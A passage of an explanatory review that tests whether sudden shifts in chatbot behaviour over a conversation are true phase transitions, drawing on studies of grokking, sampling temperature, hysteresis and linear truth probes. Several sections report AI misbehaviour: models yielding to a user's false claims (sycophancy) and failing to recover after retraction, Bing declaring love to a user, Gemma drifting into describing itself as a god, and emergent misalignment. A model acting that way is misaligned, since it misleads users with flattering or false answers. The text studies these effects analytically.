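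Finally, researchers try to make the curves collapse onto one another. They divide χ by one power of N and multiply the distance from the transition by another. If the right powers put every size on the same curve, the same pattern holds at all sizes. Toji, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Phase transition on a context-sensitive random language model with short range interactions*, applied all of these checks to an artificial language with texts of 16 to 4,096 symbols. They found growing fluctuations and a collapse, although each symbol interacted only with its neighbours. A static chain with such short-range interactions would have no phase transition. But these texts grow from the inside as one symbol splits into two, so they suggest that symbols now far apart may have interacted when the text was short. A chatbot only adds tokens at the end, so the result doesn't carry over directly.

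A collapse is much weaker evidence when the curves don't come from different sizes of one system. *Phase-Transitional Scaling* treats some abilities of language models as phase transitions, partly because S-shaped curves fitted in 47 of 48 comparisons and results from different architectures collapsed onto a common curve. But equation 9 also gives an S-shaped curve, and if the threshold and steepness are fitted separately for each curve, S-shaped curves will collapse onto a common curve regardless of what produced them.

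### A testable claim about grokking

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made a much better case in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*. In grokking, a neural network memorises its training examples and only much later starts to get new ones right. Many researchers have called this a phase transition based on steep curves from a single system size.

Bi and colleagues trained small networks to add numbers on a clock with p hours. On a 53-hour clock, for example, 50 + 10 = 7. Their size variable was p, which was always prime so that the task kept the same structure. They kept the network the same, because changing its number of parameters would have replaced the system instead of enlarging it. Their control variable was the fraction of the p² possible sums used for training.

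They computed their order parameter from how the network's activations varied across sums it had not trained on. They divided the variation along the five strongest directions by the variation along all the others and took the logarithm, which rises when the activations become organised around a few patterns.

The first sweep covered 13 primes p from 53 to 251 and ten training fractions, with 50 random seeds for each combination. The curves got steeper as p increased, and the curves of a Binder-like ratio crossed near a training fraction of 0.39. The researchers then fitted two formulas to the peak in fluctuations, a power law in p and one that levels off. They compared the fits using the Akaike information criterion, which penalises error and extra parameters, and the power law scored better by 11.4 points. In a second sweep, with six primes up to 397 and more closely spaced fractions, the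 margin rose to 16.8. If each prime counts as one data point, the squared error of the levelling-off formula was about 16 times that of the power law.

The paper lists four results that would have counted against a transition: curves that did not sharpen, crossings that drifted with size, a peak that levelled off, or crossings that disappeared in the second, finer sweep. None of these occurred, but the estimated crossing moved from 0.39 in the first sweep to 0.418 in the second, more than the spread of 0.019 among the second sweep's crossings. The first sweep included no fractions between 0.35 and 0.40 or between 0.40 and 0.50, so the move may only reflect its coarse spacing.

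The largest prime was also only about 7.5 times the smallest, and Bi and colleagues tried only one formula in which the peak levels off, so their data would still fit a peak that stops growing at some larger p. They also could not determine whether the transition is abrupt or continuous. The Binder-like ratio developed the negative minimum expected of an abrupt transition, but the individual runs did not form two clusters. Grokking happens in training rather than in conversation, but it would be reasonable to ask for the same kind of evidence from anyone who claims a phase transition in dialogue.

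### Changing the sampling temperature

Most attempts to find phase transitions in the output of language models have varied the sampling temperature. Arnold and colleagues developed a way to look for these transitions automatically, without choosing an order parameter first. At each temperature, they calculate how well an ideal classifier could tell texts generated slightly below it from texts generated slightly above it. A peak marks a temperature where the output changes quickly.

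In the smallest Pythia model, this method found the change near T = 0.5 and another near T = 0.02, below which the output was almost deterministic. A near-tie between two tokens could be enough to cause such a peak. If their scores differ by 0.05, the model picks the leader 73% of the time at T = 0.05 and 99% of the time at T = 0.01. Every output was ten tokens long, so the study can't show whether either change sharpens with length.

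Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima (2026) did vary the text length in *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages*. They first circulated this work in 2024 under a different title, and it prompted several of the later temperature studies. They had a 160-million-parameter Pythia model write 10,000 texts at each length and temperature, replaced every word with its part of speech, and calculated χ with m as the share of proper nouns in a text.

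Above a temperature of about 1, χ settled at a finite value as the texts got longer. Below it, χ grew in proportion to text length, up to 1,024 words and symbols, the longest length tested. The pattern was similar in Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and in small models trained on five other languages.

The growth below T = 1 comes from repetition. At low temperatures, one text may repeat a phrase about schools in the United States while another repeats a phrase with no proper nouns, so their shares of proper nouns stay different however long the texts run. Differences between prompts can't explain this, because every text had the same blank start. This result is the best evidence of behaviour like a phase transition in a real language model.

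Nakaishi and colleagues conclude that χ becomes infinite as texts grow without limit. The theorem by Zekri and colleagues rules this out for a model with a fixed context window, because sampling will eventually break any loop and a long enough text will pass through all of them. χ must therefore stop growing at some text length, which might be a few thousand words just below T = 1 and astronomically many at T = 0.4. Researchers would have to enlarge the context window along with the text to study the strict limit.

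Nakaishi and colleagues also found that at T = 1 the correlation between two parts of speech falls as a power of the distance between them, as it does in human writing. Physicists often take such power laws as a sign that a system is at a transition point. Kühn and Rosenow show that this inference is unsafe in *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages* (2026). They built artificial languages in which a symbol at the top of a tree produces symbols below it, and so on down to the words. They could calculate the exact probability of each next word, so training errors could not affect the results.

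Across the tested temperatures, the correlations approximately followed a power law. Raising the temperature weakened them and made them fall off faster with distance, but the change was smooth. The power law arises because doubling the distance between two words adds about two steps to the path connecting them through the tree. If each step preserves 80% of the correlation, every doubling multiplies it by 0.64, which is a power law at any temperature. The power law that Nakaishi and colleagues found therefore adds little to the case for a transition, although this doesn't contradict the growth they measured.

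#### Does the peak keep growing?

Ruan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Criticality in Large Language Model Temperature Scaling*, studied more recent models from the Qwen3 family, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They generated 1,000 texts at each temperature, usually 300 tokens long, and calculated χ from the lists of numbers that the models use to represent tokens. In every model, χ peaked near T = 1.4.

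Ruan and colleagues fitted a power law on both sides of the peak, in which χ varies as the distance from the peak temperature raised to the power −0.1. With this exponent, coming ten times closer to the peak raises χ by only 26%. In a two-dimensional Ising magnet, where the exponent is −1.75, it would raise χ about 56-fold. A 26% rise is hard to tell from the rounded top of an ordinary smooth peak.

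Text length offers a better test, because the peak of a phase transition should keep getting higher as texts get longer. Ruan and colleagues report that their curves converged as the length rose from 100 to 300 tokens, and they present this as a sign that the result is stable. But if the height of the peak has converged, the change is a crossover. They also fitted the exponent at 200, 400 and 500 tokens, but a plot of the peak's height against length is needed to show whether the peak keeps growing.

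The peak was higher in larger models, but those models represent each token with a longer list of numbers, so the heights can't be compared directly. The curves for different models and types of prompt also did not collapse onto one another. Ruan and colleagues say the results closely resemble a continuous phase transition, though they add that text generation is not a system in equilibrium and needs further study. The resemblance looks weaker than they suggest, given the tiny exponent and the reported convergence.

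A chatbot's sampling temperature normally stays the same throughout a conversation, so a transition that occurs as temperature varies could not by itself explain why turn 11 differs from turn 10. To explain that difference, researchers would need to find the same kind of growth when they vary something that changes during a conversation, such as the share of hostile messages.

### What could count as size in a dialogue

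The number of turns is the obvious measure of a conversation's size, but it is often the control variable in the growing-quantity explanation, and one test can't use it as both. The number of model parameters is a poor choice for the reason Bi and colleagues gave. Other candidates are the length of the context window, the number of chatbots taking part, and the size of a structure the model has to learn from its context, such as a graph.

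Researchers have argued over whether the random language model, a toy system that generates sentences from random grammar rules, has a phase transition. *Absence of Phase Transition in Random Language Model* (2021) reports none, with calculations for grammars of two to ten symbols. *Robustness of the Random Language Model* (2023) replies that a transition appears as the number of symbols goes to infinity. Both can be right, because a system can be smooth for every finite number of symbols and still become singular in that limit.

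De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, measured the system's size by the number of chatbots. He placed copies of a small model on a square grid. Each copy in turn was given the states of its four neighbours, "yes" or "no", and chose its own. De Nobili varied the sampling temperature on grids of different sizes. With one model, Phi-4-mini, the peak in fluctuations grew as the width of the grid to the power 1.75 ± 0.13, which matches the exponent for the Ising magnet.

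De Nobili also estimated how much each choice depended on the neighbours, and found almost no dependence for Phi-4-mini. The copies agreed at low temperatures because they shared a preference for the same answer, not because they influenced one another as spins do. De Nobili calls the match with the Ising exponent a coincidence.

With another model, Mistral, the peak grew in proportion to the number of chatbots. De Nobili had swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no" in half of the runs to offset the models' preferences. Near the peak, Mistral's copies were almost fully aligned in one set of runs and only about half aligned in the other. Pooling two groups that differ by a fixed amount makes a peak grow this way, as it did for the two groups of users above.

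An experiment on a conversation with one chatbot would match the grokking study more closely if it fixed the total number of messages, n, and varied the fraction that are hostile. The fraction would be the control variable and n the system size. Even then, a curve that sharpens as n grows would not be enough to show a phase transition.

### How steady growth sharpens

In equation 9, which Bigelow and colleagues derived from the gradual accumulation of evidence, the probability of the new behaviour rises from 10% to 90% as the log-odds rise from −2.2 to 2.2. If each example adds γ = 0.5 and later examples count as much as earlier ones (α = 0), this takes 4.4/0.5 = 8.8 examples. The starting log-odds, b, affect when this happens but not how many examples it takes:

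| Starting log-odds (b) | Discount (α) | Midpoint, in examples | Examples from 10% to 90% | Share of midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0 | 12 | 8.8 | 73% |
| −60 | 0 | 120 | 8.8 | 7% |
| −6 | 0.5 | 144 | 211 | 146% |
| −60 | 0.5 | 14,400 | 2,109 | 15% |

On a graph that runs from zero to twice the midpoint, the change in the second row looks ten times as sharp as in the first, although it takes the same number of examples. With a discount, the change looks ten times as sharp but takes ten times as many examples. Relative sharpening therefore doesn't prove that there is a phase transition, since steady accumulation also produces it.

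The experiment with a fixed number of messages has the same weakness. Suppose each hostile message adds 0.5 to the log-odds and each friendly one subtracts 0.5, starting from −6. With 20 messages, the midpoint comes when 80% are hostile, and the probability rises from 10% to 90% as the hostile share increases by 22 percentage points. With 200 messages, the midpoint is at 53% hostile, and the same rise takes 2.2 points. As the number of messages goes to infinity, the curve becomes a true jump at one half.

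This would meet the strict definition of a phase transition, but there is no change of regime because a single rule applies throughout. The probability curves would cross at one point, because when exactly half of the messages are hostile, the evidence cancels and the log-odds are −6 at every length. The curves would also collapse onto one curve when plotted against the number of hostile messages minus the number of friendly ones. Real models may not treat mixed evidence this way, but the example shows that sharpening, crossing and collapse of these curves do little to establish a change of regime without evidence about fluctuations.

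Finding that the change takes fewer examples as its midpoint moves later would be more informative. Researchers could delay the midpoint by steering the same model against the new behaviour. Equation 9 predicts that the rise from 10% to 90% would still take the same number of examples, or more if there is a discount. If it instead took eight examples, then four, then one as the midpoint moved later, that prediction would be wrong, and later examples would have to count for more than earlier ones. Comparing different models would be a weaker test, because under the same equation a model with twice the γ would make the change in half as many examples.

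## Whether the shift reverses when its cause is withdrawn

Steady accumulation can look as sudden as a phase transition, but removing the cause helps tell them apart. If a chatbot became hostile only because provocation built up, its replies should become polite again through the same stages in reverse as the provocation is withdrawn. If it stays hostile, something other than the current amount of provocation must be sustaining the hostility.

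### A ball in two valleys

One can picture the dialogue as a ball in a landscape with two valleys, one for polite replies and one for hostile ones. Provocation tilts the landscape. As the tilt grows, the polite valley gets shallower, but the ball stays there until the valley disappears, then rolls into the hostile one. Reducing the tilt slightly doesn't bring the ball back, because it is now in the hostile valley. It returns only when the tilt has fallen far enough for that valley to disappear.

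Hysteresis arises because the system is *bistable* between those two tipping points, meaning it has two stable states under the same conditions and its history determines which one it is in.

Litchiowong (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Affective Meaning Divergence*, turns this picture into a simple model of two people talking. Let q be the probability that a speaker tries to repair a misunderstanding. The probability on the next turn depends on the present one:

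log-odds of next q = β(αq − κ)

Here κ is a load that grows as the speakers attach different feelings to the same words, α is the benefit of repairing things together, and β is how strongly the speakers respond to drawbacks and benefits. The product βα measures the feedback between them. Litchiowong proves that if βα is 4 or less, every load has exactly one stable state, which changes smoothly as the load changes. If βα is above 4, some loads have two stable states.

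With α = 2 and β = 4, repair collapses when the load rises past 1.27 and recovers only when it falls below 0.73. If the load changes slowly enough for the conversation to settle at each step, the equation gives these values:

| Load (κ) | Repair probability as the load rises | Repair probability as the load falls |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 99% | 99% |
| 1.0 | 98% | 2% |
| 1.2 | 94% | 1% |
| 1.3 | 1% | 1% |

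At a load of 1.0, predicting what the speakers will do requires knowing which state they are in as well as the load. The regime explanation claims that this new variable is needed. Equation 9 as it stands could not produce the middle rows, because it gives one probability for each amount of evidence. But Litchiowong's equation is also a single rule, much like equation 9 with an extra term for feedback. Hysteresis would therefore count against plain accumulation, but it would not rule out a growing quantity that reinforces itself.

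### The past has to be in the text

A magnet can point either way at the same temperature because its spins store its history. With fixed weights and no outside memory, a chatbot's history can affect its next reply only through the context, so hysteresis is impossible if "the same conditions" means the same context.

If "the same input" means only the same latest message, almost all dialogue shows hysteresis. For example, a model will answer "What about the second one?" differently after a conversation about films than after one about medicines, but that difference isn't evidence of bistability.

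A useful definition has to lie between these extremes. The researcher chooses a summary of the context as the control variable, such as the number of hostile messages minus the number of friendly ones, and compares conversations that reached the same value by different routes. The conversations should have the same messages, total length, most recent messages, standing instructions and sampling temperature. Only the model's replies and the order of the messages should differ.

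Withdrawing a cause is also ambiguous in a conversation. When a user stops being rude, the earlier rude messages stay in the context until someone deletes them or the software drops them.

### Taking back a false claim

Shnaidman (2026) compared these two kinds of withdrawal in *Reset Is Not Recovery*. The experiment used seven open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and 500 multiple-choice questions from each of two benchmarks: TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and MMLU-Pro, a harder exam. Over three turns, a user suggested a wrong answer, became more confident about it and finally insisted on it. One of several attempts at repair followed. Shnaidman measured how much more probable the wrong answer was after the repair attempt than in a conversation that contained only the question.

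The smallest model, from the Qwen family, gave the wrong answers on MMLU-Pro an average probability of 9% in clean conversations and 93% after the pressure. When the user asked it to ignore the earlier preference and answer from factual knowledge, that probability fell only to 73%. Across all 14 combinations of model and benchmark, the wrong answer was still 30 percentage points more likely than in a clean conversation.

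| Attempted repair | Combinations restored to clean behaviour |
|---|---|
| User asks the model to ignore the earlier preference | 2 of 14 |
| User admits the claim was wrong | 2 of 14 |
| System instruction to ignore unsupported claims | 2 of 14 |
| Model told to verify its answer first | 3 of 14 |
| Neutral summary replaces the history | 11 of 14 |
| Question restated, with the user's claims excluded | 12 of 14 |
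| History deleted | 14 of 14 |

The last row had to come out this way because, after deletion, the prompt was exactly the same as in the clean conversation, so the model had to give the same probabilities. A better check was to delete the history but keep a final request to ignore any earlier preference. This also restored all 14, even though the wording was different from the clean conversation.

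The low counts at the top partly reflect a strict standard. On TruthfulQA, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave the wrong answer only one point more probability after the user's request than in a clean conversation. It still counted as not restored because its accuracy was three points lower, and the standard allowed a drop of only one.

Shnaidman calls the increase in probability that remains after a retraction "sycophancy hysteresis", where sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with the user. But accumulation also predicts that some of the increase will remain. Suppose the log-odds of the wrong answer start at −2.2, each of the three pressure turns adds 1.5, and a retraction subtracts 1.5. The probability rises from 10% to 91%, then falls only to 69%, because the retraction cancels just one of the three arguments. This calculation does not involve a second stable state.

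Removing the pressure turns one at a time gave similar results. In five combinations with large leftover effects, keeping all three pressure turns in the context made the wrong answer on average 46 points more probable than in a clean conversation. Without the strongest turn the excess was 41 points, with only the weakest turn it was 28, and with none it was close to zero. Shnaidman sees a clear boundary at complete removal, but accumulation would also leave some excess as long as any pressure remained. The weakest turn came first, so its large effect is consistent with the discount in equation 9, which gives the first piece of evidence the most weight.

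Shnaidman also left the whole history in place and added a block of trusted evidence. Average accuracy rose to 92.9%, compared with 36.8% when the user asked the model to ignore the pressure. The evidence came from the benchmarks' own answers, so it did more than undo the pressure. On MMLU-Pro, no model got more than 46% right in clean conversations, but with the evidence they averaged 90%. This shows that strong contrary evidence can outweigh the pressure, as accumulation predicts, although strong enough evidence would also move a model out of a separate regime.

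In other controls, neutral conversations of the same length left no excess, so length was not the cause. Mentioning that some people give the wrong answer left an excess of 17 points, about half as much as the pressure did. However, the history also contained the model's own answers under pressure, and Shnaidman did not separate their effect from that of the user's arguments. Feedback of the kind in Litchiowong's equation would have to act through those answers.

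### The same messages in a different order

A sharper test would reach the same total by different routes. Suppose every hostile message adds 1 to a running total and every friendly one subtracts 1. One conversation has ten hostile messages followed by ten friendly ones, so the total climbs to 10 and returns to zero. Another has the same twenty messages with the friendly ones first, so the total falls to −10 and then returns. Both end with the same five neutral messages, so that the model is not simply responding to whatever came last. The competing explanations predict different endings:

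| Assumption | Which conversation ends up more hostile? |
|---|---|
| All messages count equally | Neither |
| Recent messages count more | The one with the hostile messages later |
| Early messages count more | The one with the hostile messages first |
| There are two stable states, and ten hostile messages are enough to tip the model | The one with the hostile messages first |

The last two rows give the same prediction, so a single pair of conversations can't separate them, but varying how high the total climbs before it returns to zero could. Suppose early messages count more, weighted by position as in equation 9, with a discount of α = 0.5 and a first message worth 1. Then the log-odds end 1.2 higher than they started if the total climbs to 4 and returns to zero, 2.1 higher if it climbs to 8, and 3.4 higher if it climbs to 16. This leftover increase grows gradually with the height of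 the climb. With two valleys, there should be almost no leftover until the climb passes the tipping point, and then a large one.

The researcher should run the sweep once with the model's own replies in the context and once with the same scripted replies in every conversation. If the large leftover shift disappears with scripted replies, that would suggest the model's own replies were sustaining it through self-reinforcement. The prediction test described earlier would still be needed to determine whether explaining the behaviour requires a new rule.

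### How long a behaviour persists

Weaker evidence comes from measuring whether a behaviour in one reply makes the same behaviour more likely in the next. Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, gave models series of related questions and recorded whether each reply contained a factual error, a refusal or sycophancy. They added the probability that a behaviour continues once it is present to the probability that it stays absent once it is absent. The sum is 1 if the previous reply makes no difference and 2 if the behaviour never changes.

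The sum averaged 1.31 for three open models and was highest for refusals, at 1.57 and 1.59 on two datasets. On the first dataset, models refused 90% of the time after a refusal and 33% after an answer.

But the order of the questions could produce much of this persistence. Simhi and colleagues followed each question with the most similar one remaining, so dangerous requests tended to come one after another. Even a model with no memory of the conversation would refuse several of those in a row. When the researchers shuffled the topics, the persistence weakened. They take this to mean that history has less influence in an incoherent conversation, but shuffling would also weaken the persistence if similar questions had caused the runs.

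To address this problem, they held the question fixed and compared replies that followed different behaviour. The sums were then only 1.03 to 1.20, including 1.17 and 1.05 for refusals. These figures aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones, because the check covered one model and only questions that had produced the behaviour some of the time. Still, they suggest that the questions account for most of the persistence in refusals.

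The remaining carryover looks too weak to produce two stable states. If only the latest reply matters, a sum of 1.17 means that a refusal makes the next refusal 17 percentage points more likely, and the one after that only 3 points more likely. Simhi and colleagues found that the latest reply mattered most but that replies two and three turns back also had some influence, so the carryover lasts somewhat longer than this calculation implies.

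### A single resting level

Some researchers argue that long conversations settle around one state. In *Drift No More?* (2025), Dongre, Rossi and colleagues had models rewrite a passage over eight turns. The instructions required three bullet points and a formal academic tone, while the user kept asking for something more conversational. At each turn, they measured how far the model's next-token probabilities diverged from those of GPT-4.1, the reference model. The divergence fluctuated but did not keep growing.

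They described this with a simple equation:

change in divergence = a + b × current divergence + noise

If b is negative, high values tend to fall and low values tend to rise. The expected change is zero at the resting level, −a/b. With reminders of the original instructions, the estimated resting level fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model but rose slightly, from 14.8 to 15.7, for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. In a second experiment, with simulated customers of shops and airlines, reminders reduced the average divergence by 6% to 12%.

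The fits are weak evidence of a pull towards the resting level. If the divergence at each turn were an independent draw around a fixed average, b would be −1, because a high value would usually precede a lower one by chance. Three of the six estimates of b lie between −0.95 and −1.05. Another, for the smaller Llama model with reminders, is −2.44. At that value, every departure from the resting level would change sign and grow by 44% on the next turn, so the level would be unstable. The estimates may be this erratic because eight turns contain only seven changes.

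This method also could not have found a second stable level. It fits a straight line, which crosses zero only once, whereas a system with two stable levels would need a curve that crosses zero three times, once at each stable level and once at the unstable level between them. To look for a second stable level, researchers would have to start some conversations from a state that has already drifted a long way. Dongre and colleagues do provide evidence that drift does not always grow with conversation length, at least in conversations this short.

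### The content of the last message

A chatbot may also shift because the user has just sent a different kind of message, even if nothing has accumulated and the regime has not changed.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found some support for it inside three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded each model's activations while it played up to 275 roles, such as a ghost or a consultant, and while it behaved normally. The difference between the average activations in the two conditions gave a direction, and a reply's position along it indicates how much the model is acting as its usual assistant self.

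The researchers then had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed close to the assistant end when the user wanted help with code or writing, but moved away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI. Requests for a checklist or a technical explanation kept a model there, while emotional disclosures and demands that the model describe its own experience moved it away from the assistant end.

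To find out what drove these movements, Lu and colleagues tried to predict a reply's position from the meaning of the user's latest message alone. Their predictions accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in position (R² of 0.53 to 0.77), but only 10% of the variation in how far the position had changed since the previous reply (R² of 0.10). They concluded that a reply's position depends most strongly on the latest message rather than on the model's previous position.

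Part of Kevin Roose's conversation with Bing fits this explanation. His request to hear about a shadow self closely resembles the messages that moved these models away from the assistant end, and Bing gave sensible advice when he asked about rakes. But Bing went back to declaring its love right after giving that advice, which doesn't fit, since nothing in a question about rakes would prompt a declaration of love.

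The two R² figures do not rule out an effect of the earlier conversation, because very different mechanisms can produce them. Suppose that history has no effect, that the latest message accounts for 65% of the variation in position, and that the rest is noise. Suppose also that the effects of neighbouring messages have a correlation of 0.55, because users tend to stay on a subject. The latest message would then predict the change in position with an R² of about 0.10, because most of its effect was already present one turn earlier.

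Now suppose that the model's position depends entirely on the conversation's history. Each conversation has a slowly changing mood that sets the position, and the user's messages merely reflect that mood. The latest message would again predict the position well and the change badly. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the user's message depends on the conversation so far. Their figures also leave 23% to 47% of the variation in position unexplained, and earlier messages could explain some of it.

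Sending the same final message after different histories would distinguish these possibilities. If a request for comfort puts the model in the same position after ten turns of coding as after ten turns of distress, the last message is enough to explain the shift. If the positions differ, the earlier text matters, and the sweep described above can help show whether its effect accumulates or whether it holds the model in one of two states.

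### Slow recovery as a warning

If a conversation does have two valleys, there may be signs that it is about to leave one. A valley flattens before it disappears, so a ball pushed up its side takes longer to roll back. In Litchiowong's equation, with α = 2 and β = 4, 17% of a small disturbance remains after one turn at a load of 1.0, 48% at 1.2, 71% at 1.25, and nearly all of it at the tipping point. Researchers call this slower recovery critical slowing down. When they can't disturb a system themselves, they look for larger natural fluctuations and for successive measurements that are more alike.

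Chatbots are unusually easy to test directly because a researcher can copy a conversation at any turn. The researcher can then insert a distracting question into the copy and count how many turns the model takes to return to what it was doing. Repeating this at later turns would show whether recovery slows as the conversation goes on.

Growing fluctuations are a less reliable sign of a change of regime, because steady accumulation also produces them. If the log-odds of a hostile reply vary by 0.5 on either side of −4, the probability ranges from about 1% to 3%. If they vary by the same amount around −1, it ranges from 18% to 38%. The second range is about ten times as wide even though no valley has flattened, so researchers should measure fluctuations in log-odds.

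Other sciences have had mixed results with these signals. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) reviews several successes. Yeast populations recovered more slowly as experimenters pushed them towards collapse, and so did cyanobacteria under increasing stress from light. Researchers also found warning signs in a lake after adding a predator to change its food web, using a neighbouring lake for comparison.

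The same review describes two ways that slowing down can fail as a warning sign. Some systems shift without slowing down first. In one simulated food chain, a small increase in environmental randomness wiped out the top predator, but the size of the fluctuations gave no warning. A large outside shock can also move a system before any valley has flattened, as a single shocking message might do to a conversation. Other systems slow down without reaching a tipping point, because a smooth, reversible change can also flatten a valley temporarily.

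Fluctuations can shrink before a collapse. Titus, Gelbaum and Watson (2019), in *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching*, simulated a population whose territory gradually shrank. The valley around its stable state became narrower but no shallower, so the population recovered faster from each disturbance, but a random disturbance also became more likely to push it out of the valley. Someone relying on critical slowing down as a warning sign would have thought the population was becoming more stable.

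Litchiowong looked for warning signs in 652 discussions between Wikipedia editors, 389 of which ended in a personal attack. The theory predicted that fluctuations would grow before the attack. Fluctuations in the measure of how differently the speakers felt about shared words instead shrank, and by more than in discussions that stayed civil. Litchiowong suggests that they had peaked earlier and were already falling as the conversation settled into its new state. That is possible, but a theory that can explain both growth and shrinkage is hard to test. Results from 1,169 Reddit discussions were weaker and mixed.

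Wilkat, Rings and Lehnertz (2019), in *No evidence for critical slowing down prior to human epileptic seizures*, examined recordings of 105 seizures in 28 patients. Only about one in seven of the roughly 1,650 recording sites showed a statistically significant change before seizures, and most of those changes pointed to faster recovery, not slower. Seizures had seemed a promising place to look for slowed recovery because they begin suddenly and doctors can record the brain for days beforehand.

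## Whether the model's internal representations reorganise

Researchers who have a language model's weights can record all of its activations, the numbers its layers compute on the way to each token, whereas doctors can record only a small part of a patient's brain. These recordings are useful because transcripts can be misleading about whether the model's internal representations have reorganised. As in the tipping formula, replies can switch from polite to hostile when one score narrowly overtakes another, with no other change inside the model. Hostility in two models might also rise along the same smooth curve, in one because a single internal quantity grew and in the other because one quantity gradually replaced another as the main influence on its replies.

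The usual tool for reading activations is a linear probe. Researchers record activations for examples they have labelled, such as true and false statements, and use logistic regression to find the weighted sum that best separates the two groups:

φ = w·h + c

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights, c is a constant, and φ is the estimated log-odds that the statement is true. φ rises as the activations move in the direction defined by w. A probe can detect information that the model never uses. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

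### Answers that change sign during a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, followed one such direction in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They wrote yes-or-no questions and, at each stage of a conversation, added a question once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", recording the activations at the answer word each time. This let them score even answers the model would not have given.

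Lampinen and colleagues trained their first probe on generic questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, with no conversation beforehand. After a user announced that it was opposite day and the script gave false answers to two questions, this probe scored false answers as more factual than true ones. It may have learned to detect the answer the model was expected to give, which is normally the true one. The researchers therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data, still labelled by the real facts, and used the improved probe from then on.

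They summarised its scores as a margin, summed over all the questions q:

margin = Σ [φ(q, true answer) − φ(q, false answer)]

If the true answer to a question scores 2 and the false one −2, the question contributes 4 to the margin. If the scores later become −1 and 1, it contributes −2.

In one conversation, a model discusses its own consciousness. In another, it explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. In both, the margin for questions about the topic started positive and ended negative, while the margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same. The accuracy of Gemma's answers changed in a similar way:

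| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

The researchers replayed both conversations from scripts, and Gemma had not written its side of either. The margin flipped in much the same way when they repeated the consciousness conversation with Gemma's own replies. The activations depend on the text and not on who wrote it, but the replayed scripts show that the flip does not require text that the model would have written itself.

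Subject matter alone did not flip the margin. The margin hardly moved when the user asked for a science-fiction story and the reply described a civilisation inside the sun. It moved more with a story about a conscious language model that shared Gemma's name, but still much less than in the conversations.

In another script, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious. After a few turns, the margin swung back and forth as the model took one side and then the other. Steady accumulation doesn't easily explain this, because each message adds little to the evidence already in the context. The role the model plays in the current message explains it better, and fits Lu and colleagues' finding that a model's position on the Assistant Axis depends mostly on the latest message. The chakras margin also rose substantially, though not above zero, after one extra turn in which the model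 criticised its earlier claims.

### A change of sign or a new organisation?

The probe's weights are the same at every turn, so the margin measures movement along one fixed direction. It can fall smoothly from 4 to −2, so crossing zero does not by itself show that the model's representations have reorganised. The scores on generic questions are also evidence against a wholesale reorganisation, because they should have changed too if the model had started using this direction for something else entirely.

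A probe can also flip because it mixes two quantities. Suppose the activations contain one number for whether an answer is true and another for whether it suits the current role, each either 1 or −1, and the probe adds the first to twice the second. When the role is an honest assistant, a true answer scores 3 and a false one scores −3. When the role calls for a false answer, the true answer scores −1 and the false one scores 1. The true answer's margin over the false one falls from 6 to −2, although the number for truth has not changed.

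Many existing probes seem to mix truth with other things, as von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues found in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026). They told three models, including Gemma 3 27B, to play characters such as a flat-earther, and placed both true and false answers after the same instruction. In Llama 3.3 70B, one earlier probe ranked true answers above false ones only 33% of the time, worse than guessing. A new probe, trained partly on questions where an instruction demanded the wrong answer, ranked true answers higher 98% of the time in Llama and at least 90% of the time in the other two models. The models' activations still separated true from false while they were playing a character.

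Lampinen and colleagues used the opposite-day examples for the same purpose, yet their probe still flipped. The difference might come from the long conversations, the choice of questions or where in the answer they read the activations. Von Klinski and colleagues tested only single turns.

If a model's representations reorganised, a newly trained probe might find the same information in a different direction. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) compared truth probes before and after further training. Training models to play historical figures left the direction almost unchanged, with a cosine similarity of about 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The similarity was only about 0.58 after training that caused emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples becomes harmful more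 broadly.

However, in another comparison in the same paper, the value for historical figures was 0.82. It was 0.40 after a more thorough kind of character training, which moved false claims less far towards the true end of the scale than emergent misalignment did. The angle between two probes is therefore a poor measure of how much a model has changed. These changes also came from altering the weights. When Sturgeon and colleagues assigned the role only through a prompt, the truth scores barely moved.

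Directions can shift within a conversation too. *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026) trained a separate probe for agreement at each turn of a discussion. Each probe's direction was most similar to those from neighbouring turns, which suggests a gradual drift. Some of this may reflect changes in wording between turns, and some probes may have been unreliable, since a turn needed only five examples of each kind to qualify.

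A steering experiment by Lampinen and colleagues is better evidence that a model's internal workings can change. When there was no conversation, steering the activations just before the answer in one direction made "Yes" more likely. After the chakras conversation, steering in the same direction made "No" more likely. In equation 9, steering adds a·m to the log-odds with the same a whatever the text, but a would have to change sign to fit this result. The effect did not reverse in the consciousness conversation. The researchers tested only the beginning and end, so they can't tell when it reversed in the chakras conversation. They also acknowledge that the experiment concerns different activations from those behind the margin.

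### A map made of words

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR* ("in-context learning of representations"), studied a simpler task in which the correct internal arrangement is known. They placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", on a four-by-four grid and took a random walk across it, moving to a neighbouring word at each step. Llama-3.1-8B received only the resulting list of words. They measured its accuracy as the total probability it gave to the current word's neighbours, the only valid next words.

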